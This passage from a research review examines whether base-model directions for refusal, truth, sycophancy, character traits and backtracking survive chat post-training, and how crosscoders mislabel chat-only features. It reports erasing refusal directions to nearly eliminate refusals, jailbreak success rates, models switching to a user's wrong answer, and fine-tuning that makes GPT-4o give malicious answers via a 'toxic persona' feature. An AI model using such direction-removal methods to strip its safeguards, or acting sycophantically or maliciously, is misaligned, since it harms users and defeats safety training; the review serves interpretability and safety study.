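Refusal rates in base models vary widely. *SafeEvo* (2026) measured rates of 15% to 48% on another set of harmful queries. It also extracted a circuit with less than 1% of the parameters from each base model. The circuit refused every harmful query when run on its own, and disabling it in the full model cut refusals to below 1%. The 100% refusal rate covers only harmful queries, so it does not show that the circuit can tell them from harmless ones. The drop in refusals after disabling the circuit is better evidence that the base model has a mechanism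 its refusals depend on.

### Did the base models learn to refuse from chatbots?

Critics of the 2024 study questioned whether its newer base models were really base models. By the time Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 were in training, the web contained many ChatGPT transcripts, including apologies and refusals. Google had also filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. Alibaba's report on Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, describes pretraining data that included high-quality instruction data and synthetic text written by earlier Qwen models. If Qwen 1.5 was trained on similar data, its base model had already seen examples of chat-model behavior, so finding the chat model's refusal direction in it would be unsurprising.

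The main reply is that LLaMA 1 refused about half of the requests, even though all of its web text predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Pythia 12B, whose training data come from a collection published in 2020, refused 13%. With the added introduction describing a helpful and polite assistant, Pythia refused every harmful request, although many of these refusals were again claims of incompetence.

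A base model could learn to refuse without any chatbot text in its training data. It predicts how a document continues, and people described as assistants often decline improper requests. Online text also contains many sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that", most of them unrelated to safety. One participant in the discussion remarked that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". On this view, the base model represents refusal as something certain characters do, and post-training makes the model play such a character consistently.

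Pretraining without chatbot text can produce refusals, but it has not clearly produced the chat model's refusal mechanism. That mechanism transferred cleanly only in the two pairs whose pretraining data may have contained chatbot text. LLaMA 1 is only one model, and it is less capable than the others, so something other than contamination may explain the difference.

If the base model has a refusal direction, how it acquired that direction doesn't affect subtracting the activations of one particular base-chat pair, but it does affect whether findings from that pair generalise. A result from Qwen 1.5 may be weak evidence about a base model trained only on ordinary text.

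### The base direction often fails in the chat model

Du and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They computed refusal directions in the base, supervised fine-tuned and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and found that the base direction had a very low cosine with the other two. They then used the base direction to steer the chat model, and repeated this for Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the pairs in which the 2024 study had reported a shared mechanism. The table gives the percentage of 100 prompts that each chat model refused:

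| Chat model | Harmful, unchanged | Harmful, chat direction erased | Harmful, base direction erased | Harmless, unchanged | Harmless, chat direction added | Harmless, base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 1 | 95 | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98 | 0 | 87 | 2 | 75 | 9 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85 | 4 | 13 | 3 | 68 | 27 |

In Llama and Gemma, the base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the chat model. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction, and that it transfers from chat to base but only to a limited extent from base to chat.

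The paper's Qwen results support transfer more strongly than this conclusion suggests. Erasing the base direction cut the chat model's refusals from 85% to 13%, nearly as much as erasing the chat model's own direction did. Adding the base direction worked less well but still raised refusals of harmless requests from 3% to 27%. Qwen's base and chat models may share much of their refusal mechanism, which would fit the suspicion that the base model had already seen chat-like data.

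The Llama comparison has two weaknesses. Du and colleagues chose the most effective token position separately for each model, so they read the base direction at the fourth-to-last token of the prompt, the fine-tuned one at the second-to-last and the chat one at the last. The models also used different templates. Activations at different tokens carry different information even within one model, so some of the gap between the directions may come from where the researchers measured them. Token position cannot explain the Gemma result as easily, since both of its directions came from the last token at the same layer, although the templates still differed.

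The Llama base direction was also weak in the base model. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, and erasing its own direction lowered this to 17%. Adding the direction to harmless prompts worked better, producing refusals 59% of the time. Since erasing the direction barely reduced refusals of harmful requests in its own model, there was little reason to expect it to stop them in another model.

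### How both results can be true

The two studies mostly ran different experiments. In Gemma and Qwen, the 2024 researchers steered the base models, using directions from both the base and chat versions, while Du and colleagues steered the chat models. The 2024 researchers did steer a chat model with a base direction in the LLaMA 1 and Vicuna pair, and they too found that erasing that direction failed.

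The steering strength also differed. The 2024 researchers multiplied the direction by an adjustable factor before adding it, while Du and colleagues added it at its original length. If a base model separates harmful from harmless prompts less sharply, its direction will be shorter and push the chat model less. This could explain part of the failure to induce refusals, but not the failure to stop them, because erasing a direction does not depend on its length.

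A small example shows how transfer can succeed only from chat to base even when every feature stays in place. Suppose both models represent "this request is harmful" along $(1,0)$, with a strength of 3 on harmful prompts. Post-training adds a separate signal, "decline this", along $(0,1)$, with a strength of 4. Harmless prompts produce $(0,0)$ in both models. The base model's refusal direction is then $(3,0)$ and the chat model's is $(3,4)$, with a cosine of 0.6. Suppose also that the base model refuses according to the first coordinate and the chat model according to the second:

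| Direction | Steered model | Prompt | Change in the coordinate that controls refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, added | Base | Harmless | Rises from 0 to 3 |
| Base, added | Chat | Harmless | Stays at 0 |
| Chat, erased | Base | Harmful | Falls from 3 to 1.9 |
| Base, erased | Chat | Harmful | Stays at 4 |

The chat direction contains the harm signal, so using it changes the base model's refusals. Using the base direction does not change the chat model's refusals, because the chat model relies on a signal that the base direction lacks. Erasing the chat direction weakens the base model's signal by only about a third, but that could greatly affect a model that refuses only half the time.

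In this example the models share a basis. For a harmful prompt, subtracting the base activation $(3,0)$ from the chat activation $(3,4)$ gives $(0,4)$, which is what post-training added. A difference in means adds up every feature that separates the two sets of prompts, so its direction changes whenever the features' relative contributions change. A low cosine between two refusal directions is therefore not evidence, by itself, that any feature moved.

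The separation between harmfulness and refusal in *HARC* makes this explanation plausible and helps account for what Arditi and colleagues saw in base models. They read the activations at a newline right after the instruction, before any template tokens that would follow it in a chat. At that point a model probably represents harm but may not yet represent refusal, so base and chat models could have similar activations there and still differ at later tokens.

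The harm signal itself may also move during post-training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tracked moral concepts in OLMo through pretraining and post-training. It found a three-dimensional set of directions for moral judgement that formed during pretraining and then barely changed, with a cosine of 0.999 between a pretraining checkpoint and the final one. Post-training rotated this set once, by about 40 degrees, after which it stayed stable. The model's judgements used all three dimensions, but its refusals depended on only one, a harm signal.

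If that harm signal rotated 40 degrees with the rest, subtraction would leave a remainder 68% as long as the original on every harmful prompt, and a researcher could mistake it for something new. The example with two fixed directions would then be too optimistic for OLMo. The Llama, Gemma and Qwen experiments cannot distinguish a rotated harm signal from an added refusal signal, because both would lower the cosine between the two refusal directions.

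Refusal transfers in the opposite direction from factual knowledge, which Du and colleagues could usually transfer from base to chat models but often not back. This may be because post-trained models still use the base model's representation of facts but not its signal for refusal. The experiments also used different methods, since patching replaces a whole activation while steering changes it along a single direction.

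### Rebuilding refusal from base-model features

A finer test is to identify which of the base model's features make up the chat model's refusal direction. Galichin and colleagues, who proposed that post-training mostly changes when existing features are active, tried this on Gemma 2 2B. They computed the chat model's refusal direction at a middle layer and tried to rebuild it from the decoder vectors of their base-model SAE.

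They chose the latents in two ways. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through the chat model and picked the latents whose activation rose most on the harmful ones. Then they did the same with the base model. For each selection they found the weighted sum of decoder vectors, with no negative weights, that came closest to the chat model's refusal direction:

| Number of latents | Cosine, latents chosen on the base model | Cosine, latents chosen on the chat model |
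|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Only 5 of the 64 latents appeared in both selections. Galichin and colleagues take this as a sign that the chat model repurposes different existing features for refusal.

A cosine of 0.51 is well above chance. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream, the best combination of 64 unrelated vectors would typically reach a cosine of about 0.17 with a random direction, even if negative weights were allowed. But the rebuilt vector accounts for only 26% of the refusal direction's squared length. The other 74% could come from hundreds of other base-model features that each contribute a little, or from a direction that post-training created.

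Using more latents would not answer the question, because a dictionary this large could probably reconstruct almost any direction, including a new one. Comparing against a chat-model SAE with the same number of latents would be more informative. If that SAE also reached only about 0.5, the refusal direction would be spread over many features. If it reached 0.9, the base dictionary would be missing something important.

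Even that gap might come from the SAE's training text, since an SAE trained on web pages can miss rare features that the base model does represent. Galichin and colleagues cite earlier work in which base-model SAEs trained on conversations could approximate refusal directions, which suggests that the base model already represented at least some of the missing part. However, researchers using crosscoders have found latents for apologising that appear specific to chat models.

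The small overlap between the two selections is also hard to interpret. The researchers read the chat model's activations at the last token of the chat template and the base model's at a line break after the plain instruction. Some latents would differ between these positions even if the models were identical. Running both models on the same format would show how much of the difference comes from post-training.

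Galichin and colleagues also tested whether the rebuilt directions affect behaviour. Erasing the direction rebuilt from the 64 chat-chosen latents cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from about 100% to about 10%, as did erasing the true refusal direction. Erasing the direction rebuilt from the 64 base-chosen latents cut it only to about 70%. Adding the chat-chosen version made the model refuse about half of harmless requests, while adding the base-chosen version made it refuse fewer than 5%.

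These experiments show that some features in the base dictionary causally affect refusal in the chat model, but not that they make up the whole refusal direction. Refusal almost disappeared after erasing a vector that has a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction, even though this erasure leaves 86% of that direction's length. Joad and colleagues also found that directions that are far apart can control refusal similarly. The evidence therefore supports the view that chat tuning partly repurposed base-model features, but leaves open whether the rest of the refusal direction was already in the base model.

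### The training method also shapes refusal

Different post-training stages and methods leave different refusal directions. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compared the public checkpoints of an OLMo model after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. The base model refused few of 60 harmful prompts, and erasing its estimated refusal direction had a negligible effect. All later checkpoints refused nearly all of the prompts. A working refusal direction was present after supervised fine-tuning and stayed roughly the same through the later stages, although erasing it reduced refusals much less after supervised fine-tuning than after those stages.

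The OLMo result differs from the 2024 result on Gemma and Qwen, where the base models already had a working refusal direction. The estimate may have missed a weak direction in OLMo's base model, or the model may have had none. Each stage also used different data and training settings, so the comparison cannot show which caused a change.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, controlled the training more closely. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B each in three ways: supervised fine-tuning on 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, the same fine-tuning with added written reasoning about whether a request is safe, and ORPO, a form of preference optimisation. The settings were the same throughout, but ORPO needs pairs of better and worse answers, so it used a different dataset of about 11,000 prompts.

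In all three models, each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and away from the directions that the other methods produced. This supports Du and colleagues' finding, with every direction estimated from the same set of prompts. Random variation in the prompts is unlikely to explain these differences, because directions estimated from resampled prompts usually had cosines above 0.9 with each other. In the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen3 models, however, the cosines were 0.7 to 0.8.

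The refusal directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from fine-tuning with reasoning. In Gemma, their cosine similarity fell from 0.8 to 0.72 across the late layers. In Llama and Qwen3, the strength of the refusal direction peaked in the middle layers after ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after fine-tuning with reasoning.

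Some of this difference may come from when the models decide whether to refuse. The Gemma and Qwen3 models that had learned in training to write out their reasoning did so before answering, so they may not yet have decided to refuse at the end of the prompt. A direction measured there could partly reflect the start of a reasoning process. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the written reasoning influenced the decision, which makes this a serious possibility.

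The training method also changed behaviour. Jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into harmful answers, succeeded 72% of the time against Gemma's base model. They succeeded 31% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 8% after fine-tuning with reasoning and never after ORPO. But ORPO also made Gemma refuse 32% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, compared with under 1% for the base model and for the model trained with reasoning.

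A refusal direction from one chat model may therefore be a poor substitute for another's, even when both were trained from the same base model. Du and colleagues compared two models trained separately from one Llama base, one by the Allen Institute and one by Meta. Meta's model still refused 36% of harmful requests after they erased the Allen Institute model's refusal direction from it, compared with 1% after they erased its own.

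## Which other directions survive post-training?

Refusal is an unusual test case, because changing how a model responds to harmful requests is one of the main aims of post-training. Researchers have also compared base and chat models on about a dozen other concepts, such as truth, flattery, villainous characters and reconsidering a line of reasoning. The base model's directions for most of these concepts still work in the chat model. But the usual test is steering, which can succeed even when the chat model's own direction has rotated far from the base model's.

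### Truth

Du and colleagues found that truthfulness directions transfer well from base to chat models, although refusal directions transfer poorly. They used short true and false statements about cities, Spanish vocabulary, inventors, animals, chemical symbols and general science. For each model, they computed the truthfulness direction as the difference in mean activations between true and false statements at the last token. They used layer 12 for the Llama-3.1-8B models and layer 13 for Mistral-7B-v0.3, where their patching experiments had located the relevant knowledge.

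Du and colleagues found high cosine similarities between the directions from the base, supervised fine-tuned and chat versions of Llama on the two sets of statements they plotted. For Mistral, they reported only how well the directions transfer.

They tested transfer in two ways. The first is correlational and uses a probe, which takes the dot product of an activation $h$ with the direction $t$ and converts it to a probability, $p = \sigma(h^\top t)$. They built the probe from five of the six topics and tested it on the sixth, using either the chat model's own direction or the base model's.

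The second test is causal. They showed the model four labelled examples and a new statement, added the direction to its activations or subtracted it, and checked whether the verdict flipped. If $D$ is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", the intervention effect for a false statement is

$$\frac{D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}}}{1 - D_{\text{before}}}.$$

A model that moves from $-0.9$ to $0.62$ scores $1.52/1.9 = 0.8$, and a complete flip to "TRUE" scores 1. The results for Llama's chat version were:

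| Topic | Probe accuracy, chat direction | Probe accuracy, base direction | Intervention effect, chat direction | Intervention effect, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
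| General science | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base direction did about as well as the chat model's own direction. The same was true for the supervised fine-tuned Llama and for Mistral's chat version, where the intervention effects differed by at most 0.02. Du and colleagues left the fine-tuned Mistral out of the probe test because it did no better than chance on these statements.

The transfer scores rule out a large change in the truthfulness direction but not a moderate one, because a direction that had turned by 30 degrees would still work at 87% of its strength. The high cosines are therefore better evidence for a shared basis, but they cover only one model family.

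Differences in method may also explain some of the contrast with refusal. Du and colleagues extracted every Llama model's truthfulness direction at the same point in a plain statement, whereas the templates and token positions differed for refusal.

### Lying to please the user

Truth directions for simple statements may survive post-training while the directions for other kinds of truth shift. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on true and false claims about definitions, facts, logic and fiction, then tested them on sycophantic lies. To collect these lies, they asked a model a science question, asked again with a note that the user was an expert who favoured another answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to the user's answer.

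The probes' scores are AUROCs, the chance that a probe ranks a random honest example above a random lie, so guessing would score 0.5. On sycophantic lies, the probes scored 0.74 in the base versions of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. The probe directions for sycophancy were also less similar to those for the other kinds of truth in the chat models. Qwen models gave similar results.

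Rotating the whole residual stream preserves the angles between directions, so it could not produce this result. Post-training must have changed how these concepts relate to each other. The sycophancy direction may have moved, or interfering features may have changed and tilted the trained probes. The sycophantic lies came from answers that the models had themselves changed, so the base and chat probes may also have had different training examples.

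This evidence is correlational, and Ying and colleagues found that a direction can predict truth well without controlling the model's preference for correct answers. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, steering along most directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased that preference, while steering along a direction that predicted truth across all the kinds slightly reduced it.

Chat models seem to inherit most of the attention heads behind sycophancy from their base models. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of single attention heads in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B to find the ones that make it adopt a user's wrong answer. One group of heads carries the user's opinion to the end of the prompt, and a later group retrieves the answer. Switching off a few of the opinion heads removed most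 of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on questions with no stated opinion. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads and nine of the ten strongest retrieval heads were the same in the base model. Post-training had strengthened the opinion heads and left retrieval almost unchanged. This overlap doesn't show that the heads' directions survived, because the same head can write in a different direction after training.

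### Character traits

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as cruelty. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced a method for finding these vectors in 2025, for models that had already been through post-training. They prompted a model to show a trait and then its opposite, and took the difference between the mean activations on the two sets of answers. Galichin and colleagues summarise the work as showing that fine-tuning on personality-specific data changes a model's behaviour through persona vectors that the model already had. This evidence is about fine-tuning a chat model further, so it doesn't show whether the vectors existed in the base model.

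Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, tested that on OLMo-3-7B. To make a base model show a trait, they described a character in the third person ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm") and had the model continue with what Alex would do. They extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points in pretraining. They added each vector to the models produced by supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, and a judge model scored the answers.

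The base vectors steered all three post-trained models towards the traits. Vectors for some traits worked even when they came from a model that had completed only 0.22% of its training. Post-training mainly made the traits harder to bring out. This happened to impoliteness after supervised fine-tuning, and to evil and sycophancy only after preference optimisation. The results mostly held in a second model, Apertus-8B, although evil vectors taken during most of its pretraining had almost no effect on the chat version.

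Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, had already found that vectors from the base Llama 2 7B model could steer the chat model, most strongly when they came from layers 10 to 15 of 32. The vectors covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination, a survival instinct and refusal, and each was derived from multiple-choice questions in which one answer showed the behaviour and the other did not. The cosine similarity between base and chat vectors generally fell with depth but peaked between layers 7 and 15. This agrees with the evidence from weight averaging and sparse autoencoders that the middle of the network changes least.

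Vectors can also transfer between related fine-tuned models. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that when the standard procedure failed to extract a trait's direction from a model, a vector from a related fine-tuned version could provide it. Whether a model's whole set of traits survives fine-tuning is still unknown.

### Personas that harmful training amplifies

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* extends the evidence to a large commercial model, GPT-4o. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers fine-tuned the post-trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in one field, such as car maintenance. They compared the model before and after this fine-tuning, using an SAE trained on activations from GPT-4o's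 base model.

They ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose on 44 test questions, steered the model with each of the top 1,000, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent. In pretraining text, it activated most on quotes from morally questionable characters. In chat data, it activated on prompts that tried to get around the model's rules, especially by asking it to play an unscrupulous character. Adding the latent's decoder vector made ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better.

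This is causal evidence that a direction learned from a base model still controls behaviour after post-training. It also looks like feature drift, because fine-tuning made an existing direction more active. The latent's activation rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, before the misalignment tests detected anything. However, the researchers fine-tuned the model only briefly, and warn that longer training may require tools such as crosscoders. They also selected the ten latents for their steering effects, so the experiment cannot show what share of the base model's directions survived.

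Follow-up work suggests that the pattern extends to other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning amplified features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and requests to bypass restrictions in every model tested. The fine-tuning suppressed features for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant. But most of the 200 features that rose or fell the most had no clear link to alignment, and many tracked things like prompt structure.

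Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether misalignment depends on directions that exist before harmful fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers after prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and the differences in its activations gave a small set of persona directions. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful data reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

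Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the intervention may have blocked more than the persona. Since Nadaf started from a chat model, his results do not show whether the directions came from pretraining.

### A direction that only the tuned model acts on

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". They compared the base Llama-3.1-8B with a version that DeepSeek had trained to reason step by step. They ran both models on the same 300 pieces of reasoning written by the tuned model. In each model, they subtracted the average activation over all the text from the average activation shortly before a backtrack. The most effective window was 8 to 13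 tokens before the backtrack, usually near the start of the preceding sentence.

Adding the base model's direction made the reasoning model backtrack about as much as adding its own direction did, but neither direction made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore represents something that causes backtracking only in the reasoning model. The direction did not directly raise the probability of words like "wait", so it probably represents something more abstract.

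It is unclear what the backtracking direction represents. It was active throughout much of the text and did not reliably predict backtracking, so Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several cues for backtracking. They measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", and random noise also increased the count somewhat, though much less than the direction did. The experiment covers only one pair of models.

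The two backtracking directions had a cosine of about 0.74, an angle of 42 degrees. If this were one feature with equal strength in both models, subtraction would leave a remainder 72% as long as the feature. Ward and colleagues reasonably take the cosine as evidence of a shared representation, but subtraction requires a much closer match. As with refusal, the gap could also come from changes in the strengths of several features.

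Steering can work with an imprecise direction. The earliest persona vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the vectors at the end of pretraining, yet they still steered the chat model. At that cosine, the push along the later direction is 30% of the full push, which may be enough if the full push is strong.

### Do directions for ordinary text survive better?

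These results suggest a pattern. Directions that help a model predict ordinary text, such as truth or a villain's voice, may survive post-training better than directions that govern the assistant's own conduct. Ordinary text still gives the chat model reasons to keep the first kind, while post-training aims to change the second. The main causal tests that started from a base model's direction are:

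| Concept | Direction found in | Steered model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of simple statements | Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B base | Their post-trained versions | Works as well as the model's own |
| Behaviours such as sycophancy | Llama 2 7B base | Llama 2 7B chat | Works, best in middle layers |
| Four character traits | OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B base | Their post-trained versions | Mostly works, except evil in Apertus |
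| Toxic persona | GPT-4o base | Post-trained GPT-4o | Works |
| Backtracking | Llama-3.1-8B base | Reasoning version | Works, but has no effect in the base model |
| Refusal | Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B base | Their chat versions | Mostly fails |
| Refusal | Qwen 1.5 0.5B base | Its chat version | Partly works |

The best support for the pattern is the contrast between truth and refusal, which the same researchers measured in the same Llama models. The changed relation between sycophantic lies and other falsehoods also fits the pattern. But sycophancy and backtracking are both assistant behaviors, and directions from the base model still work for both after post-training.

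The distinction is also blurry, because people in ordinary text flatter, hesitate and decline requests too. Even the assistant's character may come partly from such text. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) links a chat model's default persona to a single direction that appears to reflect the character types the persona draws on.

A fairer test would measure how useful each direction is for predicting text. For example, researchers could erase each direction in turn from the base model, record how much the next-token loss rises on web pages, and check whether the directions whose removal raises it most also change least during post-training. None of these studies did this.

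Post-training may instead mostly preserve the signals in the middle of the network and change how later layers respond to them, an explanation that fits the results about as well. It would explain why the base model does not respond to the backtracking direction, and perhaps why base refusal directions often fail in chat models. It would not explain the changed geometry of sycophantic lies or the 40-degree rotation of moral directions in OLMo.

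The evidence is too thin to choose between these explanations. A dictionary for a single layer can contain millions of latents, but researchers have tested only about a dozen concepts. They chose these mainly because they matter for safety and because contrasting examples of them are easy to write, so the sample is not random. Most of the models tested have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Studies that start from a base model's direction are also biased, because they can show whether that direction survived, moved or stopped working, but can't find concepts that the base model never represented.

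## How many chat-model features are new?

Unlike steering with a base model's direction, a crosscoder can in principle reveal concepts that the base model never represented. It learns one dictionary from both models and gives each latent a separate decoder vector for each model. The first crosscoders seemed to find thousands of features that only the tuned model had. In the open model where researchers checked these features most closely, most were artefacts of the training method, and the number that remains depends heavily on the crosscoder's design.

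### Sorting latents by the length of their vectors

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the crosscoder in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. It reads both models' activations for the same token and computes a single strength for each latent:

$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot x^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot x^{\text{chat}} + b_j\big).$$

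With $\tilde{x}^{\text{base}}$ and $\tilde{x}^{\text{chat}}$ for the two reconstructions, training minimises

$$\|x^{\text{base}} - \tilde{x}^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|x^{\text{chat}} - \tilde{x}^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big).$$

The last term is an L1 penalty on each latent's strength times the combined length of its two vectors. If a concept helps rebuild only the chat activations, a base vector would add to the penalty without reducing the error, so training should shrink that vector to zero.

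The relative lengths of the two vectors should therefore show which model uses a latent. Minder and colleagues measure this with

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\|d^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d^{\text{base}}\|)} + 1\right),$$

which is 1 if the base vector is zero, 0 if the chat vector is zero and 0.5 if they are equally long. They call a latent chat-only if its score is at least 0.9, which means that its base vector is at most a fifth as long as its chat vector. Latents below 0.1 are base-only, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 are shared.

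Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Each latent has one vector per model, and the relative lengths of the two vectors fell into three clear clusters, one of shared latents and one of 4,000 to 5,000 latents specific to each model. The two vectors of a shared latent nearly always pointed in almost the same direction, which is rare evidence for a shared basis in a large commercial model. A few thousand shared latents had vectors that were barely aligned or even opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the tuned model uses these existing concepts in new ways, but they did not investigate. They also could not readily interpret most of the model-specific latents.

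### How the L1 penalty creates false chat-only latents

The crosscoder's penalty adds the lengths of the two vectors. An ordinary SAE trained on both activations joined end to end would instead penalize the length of the joined vector, $\sqrt{\|d^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|d^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$. If the chat vector has length 1 and the base vector has length 0.1, the joined vector has length 1.005, so the base vector adds only 0.005 to the penalized length. In the crosscoder it adds 0.1, which is 20 times as much. This larger penalty separates the latents into clusters, and Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which it causes latents to be mislabeled.

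They call one of these complete shrinkage. Suppose that a feature has the same direction in both models, with strength 10 in the chat model and 3 in the base model, and that $\lambda = 8$. If the latent contributes $c$ to the chat reconstruction and $b$ to the base reconstruction, the loss is

$$(10 - c)^2 + (3 - b)^2 + 8(c + b).$$

The minimum is at $c = 6$ and $b = 0$, because raising $b$ slightly above zero would reduce the error by 6 per unit but add 8 per unit to the penalty. The base vector is zero, so the latent looks chat-only, although the base model represents the feature at 30% of the chat model's strength.

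In latent decoupling, the base reconstruction does contain the concept, but other latents supply it. Suppose that both models represent a concept along the same direction with strength 5. Both models activate it on text A, only the chat model on text B, and only the base model on text C. An accurate dictionary would have three latents: a shared one for A, a chat-only one for B and a base-only one for C. A dictionary with two latents can do the same job if a chat-only latent covers A and B and a base-only latent covers A and C. With decoder vectors of length 1, the penalties (before multiplying by $\lambda$) are:

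| Text | Models that activate the concept | Penalty with three latents | Penalty with two latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both | 5 × (1 + 1) = 10 | 5 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 10 |
| B | Chat | 5 | 5 |
| C | Base | 5 | 5 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly and have the same loss, and the smaller one leaves a latent free for something else. But the smaller dictionary's "chat-only" latent is active on text A, where the base model represents the same concept.

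### Checking chat-only latents against the base model

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. For a chat-only latent with strength $f$ and chat vector $d$, they look for the multiple of its contribution that best fits a target vector $y$ over many tokens:

$$\beta = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \|\beta f(x_i)\, d - y_i\|^2.$$

They compute $\beta$ for each model and divide the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 means the latent explains nothing in the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it explains as much there as in the chat model.

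The choice of target determines which problem the ratio detects. For shrinkage, the target is what remains of the activation after subtracting the contributions of all other latents. In the shrinkage example, this error ratio is 3/10, or 0.3. For decoupling, the target is the crosscoder's reconstruction. In the three-text example, the chat-only latent is active on A and B while the base reconstruction contains the concept on A and C, so this reconstruction ratio is 0.5. Minder and colleagues count a latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, so neither example qualifies. A feature that is a tenth as strong in the base model would pass, so "chat-specific" can include features that are present in the base model but much weaker.

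They trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of the 26 layers in Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using web text and conversations. Both had 73,728 latents, about 100 of them active per token. One used the L1 penalty, and the other used BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents instead. For a batch of $n$ tokens, BatchTopK keeps the $100n$ activations $f_j$ with the largest values of $f_j(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$ and sets the rest to zero.

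BatchTopK should prevent shrinkage because it does not penalize the length of a useful base vector. It should also discourage decoupling because it limits the number of active latents. On text A, the accurate dictionary needs one active latent, while the misleading dictionary needs two.

The results agreed with this reasoning. Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents failed the scaling test, with error ratios as high as 0.5. Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents passed, with error ratios close to zero. Crosscoders for Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B gave the same pattern. The number of chat-only latents also changed dramatically:

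| Crosscoder | Models | Latents | Base-only | Chat-only | Chat-only share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million | 4,000–5,000 | 4,000–5,000 | 0.4–0.5% |
| L1, earlier open replication | Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 98 | 265 | 1.6% |
| L1, Minder and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 73,728 | 1,437 | 3,176 | 4.3% |
| BatchTopK, Minder and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 73,728 | 5 | 134 | 0.2% |

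The three Gemma crosscoders compare the same two models at the same layer, so the 24-fold range in their chat-only shares comes from the crosscoders and their training data. The low BatchTopK count of 134 does not mean that this crosscoder found fewer genuine differences. Minder and colleagues compared its 3,176 latents with the highest norm scores to the 3,176 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder, and more of the BatchTopK latents passed the scaling test at every threshold they chose. Some latents below the 0.9 cutoff must therefore be chat-specific by this test, so 134 is not a full count.

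### How much chat behaviour do the latents explain?

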